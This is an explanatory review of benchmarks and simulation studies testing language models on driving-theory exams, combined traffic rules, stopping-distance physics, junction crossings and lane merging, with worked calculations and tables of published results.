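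GPT-4o passed with a reported score of 88.21%. This is the plain average of its scores on the text questions (96.60%) and the picture questions (79.82%), although there were almost six times as many text questions as picture questions. Counted together, GPT-4o answered 683 of the 726 questions correctly, or 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, falls just below the pass mark with a plain average of 85.21%, but would pass if all the questions were counted together, because it answered 91% of them correctly.

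Nine of the twelve models scored above 86% on the text questions alone. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested on only 441 of the questions, scored 95.7%. GPT-3.5, which was used in the earliest closed-loop driving tests, scored 77.8% and would have failed.

But a text-only exam leaves out many of the original questions. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) used Irish and Austrian driving theory questions to test models trained for legal reasoning, and had to drop every question that depended on a picture. That left 625 of 890 Irish questions and 963 of 1,954 Austrian ones.

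Only GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, took the hazard test, and neither passed. Pei and colleagues cut the clips into still images 0.2 seconds apart and asked the models whether each image contained a developing hazard. GPT-4o flagged 270 of the 272 images that did, but also 1,139 of the 1,223 that did not. Only 19.2% of the images it flagged contained a hazard, compared with 18.2% if it had flagged every image.

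The points score depended heavily on how strictly the researchers matched alarms to hazards. They measured overlap as the time an alarm and a hazard shared, divided by the total time the two covered. GPT-4o got every available point when a 20% overlap was enough, but about half when the threshold was 50%, which is below the official pass mark of about 59%. A driver who clicked constantly would also find every hazard, so the false alarms are more informative than the points.

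One of the false alarms involved a pedestrian on the pavement near the kerb. GPT-4o advised slowing down and being ready to stop in case the pedestrian stepped out. This advice might be reasonable in a single case, but a car that followed it for every pedestrian on a pavement would make very slow progress through a town. Pei and colleagues suggest that the models lacked training on expert-labelled traffic, that their general training penalised underestimating a risk more than overestimating it, and that the prompt may have encouraged caution.

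The hazard test used images, so its result doesn't directly apply to an agent that reads text. The models that Gao and colleagues tested on text gave false alarms far less often.

Newer models still had trouble with traffic images. *OmniTraffic* (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on questions about simulated and real traffic scenes. The best model, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, answered 72.4% correctly, compared with 92.9% for ten people without special expertise. The questions differ from the UK ones, so the result doesn't show whether Gemini-3-Pro would pass the hazard test.

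### When several rules apply

Many exam questions test one rule at a time, but at a junction a driver may have to obey a speed limit, a stop sign and the right-hand rule within a few seconds. Sometimes the rules conflict. For example, drivers must stop at a red light, but they must also obey a police officer who is waving them through.

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such combinations with about 70,000 questions. The researchers used a language model to help split driving manuals and traffic codes from five countries into single rules, each linking a situation to an action, and people checked the result. They then paired rules that concern the same action and removed pairs that could never apply in the same place at the same time.

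The questions have five levels of difficulty. In the table below, "fixed" rules cover things such as signs and speed limits, and "moving" rules cover other road users. The scores are for the version that replaces the images with a written description, and all three models date from 2025.

| Rules in the question | GPT-5 pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 89.2% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
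| Two fixed rules | 87.0% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| Two moving rules | 77.5% | 77.9% | 75.4% |
| One fixed and one moving rule | 75.8% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| Two rules in conflict | 47.4% | 46.8% | 46.6% |

GPT-5 pro scored only two to six points lower with images than with text descriptions, so its difficulty with combined rules had little to do with perception. Accuracy fell further as questions involved more rules. Even GPT-5 pro scored over 20 points lower on questions with four or five rules than on questions with two.

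The low scores on conflicting rules depend partly on which rule the answer key puts first. Ma and colleagues rank the rules by a "priority principle", for which they cite two Chinese traffic laws, although the rules come from five countries. A model could therefore be marked wrong for ranking two rules as another country would. However, 30 human drivers scored over 98% on a sample of 100 questions from each level, which would be surprising if the key were arbitrary.

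Training results also suggest that the models lacked something they could learn. On the image version, Qwen3-VL 8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 35.0% of the conflict questions correctly. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 36.8%, adding retrieved reference material raised it to 40.9%, and adding fine-tuning on DriveCombo raised it to 60.2%. The fine-tuned model may have learned how to weigh rules against each other or just learned the ranking in the answer key. Testing it on conflicts from a country outside the training set could help show which.

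### From a scenario to five questions

The exams contain little calculation, but *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested it directly with AgentDrive-MCQ, a set of 100,000 multiple-choice questions that language models wrote from invented traffic scenarios.

Each scenario begins as a combination of seven properties, such as an aggressive driver, a foggy night and heavy traffic at an urban junction. A language model turns the combination into a structured file with positions, speeds and timed events. A model then rewrites the file as a plain description of 10 to 12 sentences. It uses the description to write one question in each of five styles, and gives each question four possible answers and a short reason for the correct one. Software checks the form of each question, for instance that the answers differ and that a physics question contains numbers. Another stage checks the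 questions for consistency and correctness.

The invented examples below show what each style might ask about a car following a van at 72 km/h on a wet road.

| Style | Example | ChatGPT 4o | GPT-5 Chat | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | How should the driver change the following distance in the rain? | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Scenario | What is the main danger here? | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
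| Comparative | Is it safest to brake gently, hold speed, overtake or close up? | 90.0% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Hybrid | What gap is needed if the driver adds 10 metres to the physical minimum? | 72.5% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Physics | What is the smallest safe gap if the van brakes hard? | 55.0% | 50.0% | 67.5% |

These three models had the highest overall scores of the 50 that Ferrag and colleagues tested: 82.5% for ChatGPT 4o and 81.0% for each of the other two. The scores for each question style are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 questions per style, so a gap of a few points means little. The gap between policy and physics is much too large to dismiss for that reason. Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, had the best physics score but still missed about a third of the physics questions.

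### A stopping distance, step by step

The physics question about the van can be solved once it includes the necessary numbers. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 72 km/h. The van can brake at 8 m/s², but the car behind has worse tyres and can brake at only 5 m/s², and its driver needs one second to react. The possible answers are 15, 20, 35 and 60 metres.

A speed of 72 km/h is 20 m/s, so the car covers 20 metres in the second before the driver reacts. A vehicle that brakes steadily covers a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. For the car this is 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres, so it needs 60 metres in all. The van covers 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres while it brakes. The smallest safe gap is therefore 60 − 25 = 35 metres.

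Each wrong answer corresponds to a plausible mistake. Leaving out the reaction time gives 15 metres, counting only the reaction time gives 20, and ignoring the fact that the van keeps moving gives 60. A multiple-choice score counts all three as equally wrong, although 60 metres is merely cautious and a car that follows at 15 metres will hit the van.

### Sixteen tokens

Ferrag and colleagues limited every answer to 16 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. This is enough for a letter or a brief phrase but not for the working above, so even a model that could solve the problem by writing out the steps had to answer without doing so.

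Some of the scores are hard to explain without this limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% on policy questions and 95% on scenario questions, but 0% on both physics and hybrid questions, where random guessing among four answers would give about 25%. It probably ran out of tokens while writing out its calculations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which normally reasons before it answers, scored only 11.5% overall. The ranking therefore depends partly on which models answer immediately with a letter.

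The low physics scores are thus poor evidence that language models can't work out a stopping distance. The calculation is school physics, and current reasoning models solve far harder problems when they can work through the steps. A developer could also leave the calculation to ordinary software. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 groups of studies in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* and concluded that numerical forecasting and hard safety limits should stay with specialist programs that people can check independently. Software did this kind of work for Jev by predicting the consequences of each command.

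A calculator prevents only arithmetic errors, however. The model must still choose the formula, find the right numbers in the description, and sometimes estimate a number that the description doesn't give, such as how well the car can brake on a wet road. If the model forgets to include the reaction time, the calculator will correctly work out 40 − 25 = 15, but the answer will still be wrong. AgentDrive-MCQ doesn't separate these errors from slips in arithmetic. Researchers could do so by letting models write out their working, or by asking only for the formula and its values.

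### When models write the exam

GPT-4o wrote the questions for DriveQA and also scored highest on them. It helped write AgentDrive-MCQ, along with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, and ChatGPT 4o came first on that test. This could inflate the scores, because a model may do better on its own phrasing or make the same mistakes as the answer key. Errors in the key could also lower other models' scores, because correct calculations would be marked wrong, especially in physics, where a language model supplied the key.

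Having written the questions does not seem to give a model a large advantage. Kimi K2 scored 67.5% overall on AgentDrive-MCQ, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 68.5%, both well behind the leaders. The UK questions come from material for human learners, and GPT-4o still answered 96.6% of the text questions correctly, which is hard to explain unless it knows the rules well.

But practice questions are easy to find online, and models may have been trained on some of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may also be true of American handbooks and tests. Implausible wrong answers may also have raised scores. GPT-4o scored 92.0% on the ordinary DriveQA questions but 78.9% on 1,249 harder ones, for which the researchers made the wrong answers more tempting.

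An exam question about right of way at a junction also points the model to the relevant rule. An agent on the road receives a list of vehicles and must recognise that the rule applies. In both cases the model chooses from a set of options, but none of the driving commands mentions who arrived first.

The all-way stop would allow a cleaner test. A short program could vary the arrival times, approaches and turns of up to four cars, work out the correct order, and describe the scene in text. The answer key would not rely on a language model, and new combinations would be unlikely to appear in any training data. DriveQA's picture questions come close to this, since scripts generated them. A text version would show whether a model that can recite the rule can also apply it. It could include the four-car tie, with "the rule does not decide" as a possible answer.

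## Can language models get through an intersection when they have to act?

In a closed-loop test at a junction, the agent must get its car to the other side. Unlike an exam question about right of way, which requires only one answer, this takes several decisions in a row, and a mistake in any of them can cause a crash or leave the car stationary.

### Five decisions at one junction

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a side road with a stop sign and has to go straight across a main road. The near lane of the main road begins 5.5 metres beyond the stop line, and the far lane begins 9 metres beyond it. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long.

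The agent must first choose an approach speed. From 50 km/h, stopping gently at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, so a car still at full speed 20 metres from the line has to brake much harder. The agent must then decide whether to stop. A stop sign requires a full stop even if the main road is empty, while a give-way sign does not. Finally, it must work out who has priority. Here the traffic on the main road goes first, whereas at an all-way stop the first car to arrive usually goes first.

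After that, the agent has to judge the gap. To clear the far lane, the ego vehicle must travel 9 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 17 metres. A car that accelerates steadily from rest covers half its acceleration times the time squared, so at 2 m/s² the ego vehicle needs √(2 × 17 ÷ 2), or about 4.1 seconds. A car in the far lane is 50 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It will arrive in 3.6 seconds, so the ego vehicle must wait. If it set off anyway, its front would be 13 metres past the line when the other car arrived, and its body would be blocking the far lane.

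At this acceleration, the other car would have to be at least 57 metres away, or 71 metres with a one-second margin. If the ego vehicle accelerated at 3 m/s² instead, it would need only 3.4 seconds and could just cross in front of the car 50 metres away. The right answer therefore depends on how quickly the low-level controller accelerates when given the command "faster", and a model cannot work out the answer if the scene description omits this.

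Finally, the agent must decide whether to continue once it has set off. Suppose the other car was 60 metres away at the start, so that it arrives after 4.3 seconds and the ego vehicle clears the lane with 0.2 seconds to spare. Setting off is reckless, but the agent can still correct the mistake after 2 seconds. By then the ego vehicle is 4 metres past the line, travelling at 4 m/s, and hard braking would stop it just short of the main road. After 3 seconds it is 9 metres past the line, travelling at 6 m/s, and hard braking would leave it standing across the far lane. Choosing "slower" at that point would cause a crash, so the agent must choose "faster" to get clear in time.

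| Failure | What happens at this junction | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The model assumes that the side road goes first | A crash, unless the other driver brakes |
| Gap | The model gives way in principle but accepts a gap of 3.6 seconds | A crash |
| Timing | The model accepts a long enough gap a second too late, or brakes halfway across | A crash |
| Deadlock | The ego vehicle waits for a driver who is waiting for it | No crash, but nobody gets across |

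A success rate that counts only collisions mixes up the three kinds of crash and treats a deadlock as a success.

### Programs for turning left

In *LaMPilot*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2023) had the model write a short computer program to drive the car instead of choosing a command every second. Their test set, LaMPilot-Bench, runs in an extended version of highway-env and contains 4,900 scenes, each with an instruction from a passenger. In 1,500 of the scenes, the car is at a junction and the passenger asks it to turn left, turn right or go straight on.

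The model receives the instruction, a few sentences about the traffic, and a list of ready-made functions it can use. Some functions look up information, such as the distance to another vehicle, and others set a target speed or lane. The program it writes can contain loops. In one example, GPT-4 is told to overtake on the right, and its program waits until a function reports that the right lane is safe to enter.

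The researchers tested OpenAI's models in October and November 2023. They compared GPT-4 with a licensed human driver using the arrow keys and with a standard car-following program that ignores the passenger. In one setting, GPT-4 saw three example programs. In another, a person commented on its programs for 100 practice scenes, and software stored the good ones for reuse.

| Driver | Completed the task | Collided | Neither |
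|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following program | 20.4% | 0.0% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 72.4% | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 84.7% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4, human feedback | 92.7% | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Human driver | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Most of GPT-4's failures were therefore cases where the car had not done what the passenger asked within the 60-second limit, perhaps because it was still waiting or had gone the wrong way, rather than crashes. The official test set has 500 scenes, but the percentages fit samples of about 100, so 0.9% is probably a single collision.

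These scores cover motorway and junction scenes together. If the tested scenes had the same mix as the full set, about 31% of them were at junctions. In that case, GPT-4, which failed 7.3% of all tasks even with human feedback, could have failed anywhere from none to about a quarter of the junction tasks.

The low collision rates are also partly due to the functions, which contain their own safety checks. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the language model out of time-critical work such as avoiding collisions. Llama 2's 2023 scores show how much the supporting software can do. Without examples, Llama 2 completed 20.4% of the tasks and never crashed, the same scores as the car-following program. When a model's program fails to run, the simulator switches to an autopilot, so Llama 2 was probably not driving for much of the test.

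### GPT-4 in simulated cities

A model that must choose each manoeuvre itself gets less help from ready-made safety checks. *LimSim++* (Fu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for testing such models, built from CARLA and the traffic-flow simulator SUMO. It gives the model a text description of the lanes, the nearby vehicles, the route and any traffic light. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination within 80 seconds without colliding or driving in the wrong lane.

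GPT-4 drove through an intersection, a roundabout and a ramp ten times each, and succeeded nine times in each. In one intersection example, the light changed from red to green, and GPT-4 correctly chose to accelerate. Average route completion at the intersection was 94.9%, so the failed run ended about halfway along the route. Fu and colleagues do not report whether it ended in a crash, in the wrong lane or at the time limit, so the failure cannot be attributed to a mistake about priority, gaps or timing. GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to make each decision at the intersection, which held up the simulation.

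On a separate CARLA route, GPT-4 succeeded in 90% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 50%. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that received camera images instead of text, succeeded in 20%. Fu and colleagues attribute its low score to the difficulty of judging other vehicles' motion from images of a single moment.

In *SurrealDriver*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 drive continuously to random destinations in a CARLA town. They deliberately made other road users more likely to run red lights or change lanes abruptly, and they slowed the simulation to give GPT-4 time to answer.

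One version of the agent had no special instructions. Another had safety rules that required it to stop at a red light or whenever a vehicle or pedestrian was within 10 metres, and advised it to slow down at intersections. The researchers then added a record of the agent's last few actions and, in the full version, driving guidelines based on interviews with experienced drivers.

The plain version crashed about once every 69 metres. The safety rules raised the distance between crashes to 108 metres, the record of recent actions to 198 metres and the guidelines to 363 metres. The full version's collision rate per metre was 81% lower than the plain version's, but it would still have crashed nearly three times per kilometre. These figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers had made the other drivers unusually reckless.

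Part of the gain may also come from slower driving. Dividing Jin and colleagues' collision rate per second by their rate per metre gives an average speed of 2.8 m/s for the plain version and 1.8 m/s for the full one, both slower than a bicycle, if the seconds are simulated seconds. The collision rates also don't separate junctions from other roads, or crashes in which GPT-4 ignored a red light from those in which another driver did.

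### Two GPT-4 cars meet

Ordinary software controlled the other vehicles in these city tests, but in *Can LLMs Understand Social Norms in Autonomous Driving Games?* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 controlled both cars that met at a junction without traffic lights. The junction was the middle of a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, GPT-4 received the positions of all the cars and chose "Go", which moved its car one cell, or "Stop". It answered separately for a red car and a green car, without seeing the other car's choice for that step or any record of earlier steps.

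The researchers ran 50 games without other traffic and 200 games with one to four extra cars that followed fixed plans. One car gave way to the other in 48 of the 50 games without traffic and in all 200 games with it. The other two games ended in crashes, so none ended in deadlock. But the grid has no speeds or braking distances, so GPT-4 never had to judge a gap in seconds.

Both crashes happened because the two cars entered the junction at the same time. The red car usually slowed down early, but in the sixth game it did not. In the 37th, both cars stopped on the approach and then set off at the same moment. Human drivers sometimes do this too, but they can brake when they see the other car move, whereas a move on the grid cannot be interrupted.

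The red car stopped well before the junction 1.42 times per game on average, and the green car never did. If the same car always gives way, the two will neither crash nor wait for each other. The pattern may also follow the right-hand rule. The green car's road runs from west to east and the red car's from north to south, so if the cars drove in those directions, green was on red's right and had priority. Wang and colleagues counted only whether a car gave way, not whether it was the correct one. Swapping the colours would help show whether GPT-4 was applying the rule or reacting to some detail of the prompt.

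The game's scoring did little to encourage safe driving. A car lost two points for every step, whether it moved or stood still, and five for a crash, which ended the game. A car just short of the junction needed about five more moves to finish, which would lose it ten points, so it would lose fewer points by crashing. GPT-4 still avoided crashes, which suggests that its general knowledge about driving influenced it more than the score did.

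When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for "Go", the red car's early stops fell to 0.48 per game and crashes rose from two to three. They interpret this as a trade-off between waiting time and safety, which is plausible, but one extra crash in 50 games is not evidence for it.

### When every car waits

A car can also get stuck, as if in a deadlock, without meeting any other traffic. In one of the GPT-3.5 runs on LimSim++, the car approached a junction without traffic lights. GPT-3.5 mistakenly concluded that the rules required it to halt at the stop line, stopped a long way short of the junction and stayed there until the time ran out.

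Fu and colleagues corrected such mistakes with help from human experts and stored the corrected examples in a memory. With ten stored examples, GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 50% to 100%. It drove through the junction after concluding that it did not need to stop where there were no traffic lights. The corrections came from failures in the earlier experiment, so the memory in effect contained the answers to some of the test. The model's conclusion is also unsafe as a general rule, because a junction without lights may have a stop sign or traffic with priority.

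Cautious instructions in the prompt can have a similar effect. In SurrealDriver, the agent had to stop whenever another vehicle was within 10 metres. If two such agents stopped at neighbouring entrances to a small junction, each would keep the other from moving. Jin and colleagues did not test two agents together, but even one agent stopped too much. A second language model, acting as a driving coach, rated some early driving as bad because the car stopped too often, and added a guideline to keep a consistent, safe speed.

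Whether a test reveals this kind of failure depends on how researchers score it. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026), which studies groups of cars, counts a run as a failure if any car is still waiting after 50 steps. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports collisions separately from other failures, such as timeouts. Neither study used a language model, but the same scoring would work for one.

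*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) shows why crashes and timeouts should be counted separately. In one test, GPT-4o mini followed a car that would suddenly brake hard, and the agent had to avoid hitting it without falling too far behind. With one set of eight practice drives in its memory, the agent crashed in all 20 runs. With another set, it timed out in all 20. Its success rate was zero both times, although the first agent was reckless and the second far too timid. Jia and Li also ran highway-env's intersection as a side test, where the choice of memory made no clear difference.

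People settle many of these encounters without a written rule. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), 96 people played 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controlled a car and the other a pedestrian crossing its path. Players earned points for crossing first but lost points for changing speed and for collisions, so always giving way was not the best strategy. The human rounds provide a baseline for language models, whereas the GPT-4 game on the grid had no human baseline.

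Three or more cars can deadlock even if every pair has agreed on an order, because the agreements can form a circle, as in the four-car tie at an all-way stop. To avoid such circles, *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025) has language models settle the order first within small groups of cars and then between the groups. *CoLMDriver* (2025), in which cars also negotiate in words, puts tie-breaking rules in the prompt. For example, a car turning left gives way to one turning right or going straight.

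Vehicles don't need to agree with each other if a single controller directs the whole junction. In *LIDSA* (2026), a language model directs the traffic on each approach to go, give way or share the junction. One of the tests for choosing a model repeats the same conflict to check whether the model assigns the same roles each time. Separate software detects when two vehicles are heading for the same spot and slows the later one to 2 m/s. This prevents crashes when the language model makes a mistake, so a lack of crashes doesn't prove that the model assigned priority correctly.

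### Few tests have stop signs

None of the four early tests describes a junction with a stop sign. LimSim++ and SurrealDriver have traffic lights, the grid game has an uncontrolled junction, and LaMPilot-Bench varies the traffic and the turn at its junctions. So the tests don't show whether an agent that reads the scene as text will make a full stop at a sign, wait its turn and then set off.

Driving competitions give developers little reason to care about stop signs. On the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents, running a stop sign multiplies the score by 0.8, a lighter penalty than for many other offences. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of attacks on driverless cars, required an agent that stopped fully at a stop sign and drove on when there was none. In a collection of ready-made CARLA agents, only SimLingo did so. SimLingo uses a language model, but it works from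 camera images.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, makes obeying signs the main task. It uses software checks for 34 traffic signs, which are placed on real street layouts from Moscow. At junctions where the ego vehicle must give way, the simulator holds back a line of cars on the main road and releases it just as the ego vehicle approaches, so the agent cannot pass just because the road happens to be empty. A run counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so an agent that never sets off also fails.

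Standard planning programs succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of runs across all the signs, but they had no explicit information about the signs. One of them, PlanT-2, rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after Smirnova and colleagues added the signs to its input and trained it further on examples of correct driving. None of the 17 planners was a language model. An agent that reads scene descriptions could take the same test if the description named the sign, and its successes and failures would be much easier to interpret than an overall collision rate.

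### Does the driving match the stated intention?

A model can state the right rule and then break it. Measuring how often this happens requires recording both the model's reasoning and the car's movement. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for three models that take camera images and produce written reasoning and a path for the car. Its CARLA scenes included stop signs and traffic lights.

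Other language models read the written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned the sign and whether it called for speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the car's planned movement was compatible with that intention. The results for stop signs were as follows.

| Model | Mentioned the sign, 10–20 m away | Mentioned the sign, under 10 m | Movement matched intention, 10–20 m away | Movement matched intention, under 10 m |
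|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 83.8% | 60.7% | 74% | 76% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 100% | 96.2% | 92% | 59% |
| Alpamayo v1.5 | 99.4% | 78.8% | 100% | 95% |

A car's movement may not match the text because the car has already slowed down. In other scenes, the Alpamayo cars often braked early and were already crawling while the text still called for slowing down, which may also explain Alpamayo R1's 59% close to the sign. Movement that matches the text can still be illegal, because a car that slows down as intended may roll past the line without stopping. At traffic lights, ORION's text usually mentioned the light but got its colour right only 54% to 70% of the time, so movement that matched the text could still be wrong.

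Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the text influenced the driving. They replaced the model's reasoning with other text, kept the images the same and measured the change in the planned path. On an empty road with a green light, they gave ORION some of its own reasoning that had led it to brake. This shortened its planned path over the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Although ORION's reasoning and driving often matched, the meaning of the reasoning did not control the car.

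Alpamayo v1.5 responded to the meaning of the replacement text. When it described a car in the way, the model braked on the empty road and after about six seconds was 20 metres behind its normal run. On another route, the model's own reasoning described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals, and it got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the Alpamayo models learned from real roads, and that unfamiliar simulated images probably made them rely more on the text than usual.

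These experiments don't show what happens at a junction where several cars have to take turns. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) comes closer by comparing models' answers to driving questions with their driving in 100 simulated scenes that include intersections and giving way. But its models work from images and must output low-level control signals, so a model that can state the rule could still drive badly because it controls the car poorly.

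None of the four early tests of agents that read text and choose from a menu of commands measured both whether an agent knew the rules at a junction and whether it followed them there. LimSim++ gives only a few selected examples of reasoning at junctions. In those, the driving matched the reasoning, even when GPT-3.5 reasoned incorrectly and stopped the car where there were no traffic lights.

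## How do language models merge?

A sign, a traffic light or the right-hand rule usually determines who goes first at a junction. Where two lanes become one, drivers often settle it between themselves by speeding up or slowing down. Even if the law favours the car already on the main road, its driver may brake or move over to let another car in.

### Why merging is a negotiation

Suppose two cars, A and B, are on separate roads, each 50 metres from the point where the roads join. Both are travelling at 10 m/s, so they would arrive together after 5 seconds. Each driver can hold speed, or speed up or slow down at 1 m/s². The table gives the distance between the two front bumpers when the first car reaches the merge point.

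| | B speeds up | B holds speed | B slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speeds up | Level | A leads by 8.6 m | A leads by 17.2 m |
| A holds speed | B leads by 8.6 m | Level | A leads by 12.5 m |
| A slows down | B leads by 17.2 m | B leads by 12.5 m | Level |

If the cars are 4.5 metres long, any lead in the table is enough to avoid a crash at the merge point. The cars risk a crash only when both drivers do the same thing. This includes braking, because two drivers who brake equally stay side by side until the merge point. Each driver's best choice therefore depends on what the other will do.

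A driver's choice also changes what the other driver will do. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) illustrates this with a recorded motorway merge. The joining car was ahead but slower. It sped up while the car on the main road braked, and the driver on the main road stopped braking once it was clear that the joining car would go first. Drivers in such encounters communicate mostly through their cars' movements. For example, a driver who accelerates early shows that they intend to go first.

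### How people decide who goes first

The best comparison for language models comes from *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), which tested 18 people in nine pairs on a simple Y-shaped track. Both participants in a pair saw the two cars from above and controlled only their own car's accelerator and brake. They could not see or hear each other, and neither had right of way. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash, and made them wait 20 seconds if they crashed.

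Every merge began with the cars on course to collide. The 11 starting conditions differed in relative speed and in projected headway, which is the distance between the front bumpers at the merge point if neither driver changes speed. The projected headway was 0, 2 or 4 metres, always less than a car's length, and in some conditions one car was 0.8 m/s faster than the other. Each pair drove each condition ten times, and 28 of the 990 merges (2.8%) ended in a collision.

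The driver with the projected lead usually went first. But when the projected headway was the same, the faster driver was more likely to go second. People seem to have let the car that was visibly ahead go first, and the faster car starts further back. For example, if two cars are due to arrive together in 5 seconds and one is 0.8 m/s faster, the faster one must currently be 4 metres behind.

The drivers also agreed quickly on who would go first. Usually one accelerated and the other braked as soon as they gained control. Each then held the pedal fairly steady until something prompted a new decision, so a graph of their speed consists mostly of straight lines. In five of the ten uneven conditions, the same car went first in every merge without a collision, whichever pair was driving.

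### Two copies of the same model

*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, April 2026) tested whether language models could stand in for human drivers in simulations that test driverless cars. The researchers gave the same 11 conditions to two reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate copy of the same model drove each car, and each model completed ten merges per condition.

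Each copy received a scene description once per simulated second, with both cars' speeds, the distance between the cars and the distance to the merge point. The prompt also contained the last two seconds of motion and the model's previous plan, along with instructions to avoid collisions, drive like a human, keep a conservative distance and reassess the situation regularly.

Each model chose whether to merge first or yield, and gave a reason in two or three sentences. It then wrote 20 accelerations for the car, one for each 0.2-second step of the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first five and then queried the model again. The models therefore had finer control over speed than a menu of driving commands allows, although they did not steer.

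| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges that ended in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.9 m | 9.3 m | 3.8 m |
| Average deviation from initial speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Merges in which both drivers changed speed substantially | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini crashed 28 times in 110 merges, while the people crashed 28 times in 990. Its average gap was almost the same as theirs, but that average leaves out merges that ended in a collision. A developer who compared only the gaps could have missed that Gemini crashed in about a quarter of its merges.

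o3 avoided every collision by leaving more than twice as much space. Both of its copies nearly always changed speed, whereas in almost half of the human merges at least one driver barely did. This is safe but inefficient, and it would be a poor imitation of ordinary drivers in a simulation.

Both models resembled people in some respects. A car with a larger projected lead was more likely to go first, and the gap at the merge point grew with that lead but did not depend on relative speed. The models' speed graphs also consisted mostly of straight lines.

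### The faster car

The models differed from people in how relative speed affected the order. Mohammad and colleagues fitted a formula to each set of results. For people, leaving out a small bias towards one side of the track, it is

log-odds of going first = 1.11 × projected lead in metres − 3.30 × speed advantage in m/s

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of going first divided by the chance of going second. For o3, the two numbers are 1.11 and −0.57. For Gemini, they are 0.50 and +2.12, so extra speed made a car more likely to go first. These formulas give the following chances:

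| One car's advantage | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected lead of 2 m, equal speeds | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 0.8 m/s faster, no projected lead | 7% | 39% | 85% |

The 39% for o3 is statistically indistinguishable from an even chance. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may not support reasoning about position and relative speed together, or that the models' training data contained some bias.

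In the formula for people, dividing 3.30 by 1.11 gives about 3, which suggests that people behaved roughly as if whoever was ahead three seconds before the merge point should go first. For o3, the same division gives about half a second, which suggests that its merging order depended almost entirely on who would arrive first. Merging in order of arrival is reasonable, so o3's difference from people need not be a reasoning error.

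Gemini's pattern is more worrying because Gemini usually gave priority to the faster car, which in most conditions started behind. If a human were driving the slower car in front, both the human and Gemini might expect to go first. But this is a prediction, since Mohammad and colleagues tested each model only against a copy of itself.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Each person met the same partner 110 times and could learn that partner's habits, while the models had no memory of earlier merges. Two copies of the same model also have trouble when the starting positions are even, because both get the same description and only randomness in their answers can break the tie. But only ten of Gemini's merges started that way, so at least 18 of its 28 crashes happened when one car had an advantage that could have settled the order.

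### Removing parts of the prompt

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Mohammad and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Removed from the prompt | o3 collisions | Gemini 2.5 Pro collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 25.5% |
| Recent motion | 2.7% | 38.2% |
| Previous plan | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 3.6% | 30.9% |
| Instruction to drive like a human | 1.8% | 14.5% |
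| Instruction to keep a conservative distance | 0.9% | 26.4% |
| Instruction to reassess | 0.9% | 27.3% |
| Choice between merging first and yielding | 0.9% | 38.2% |

Mohammad and colleagues report 55 merges for each variant, but their percentages fit 110. If there were 110, o3 collided between one and four times per variant, which is too few to tell which part of the prompt mattered most to its safety.

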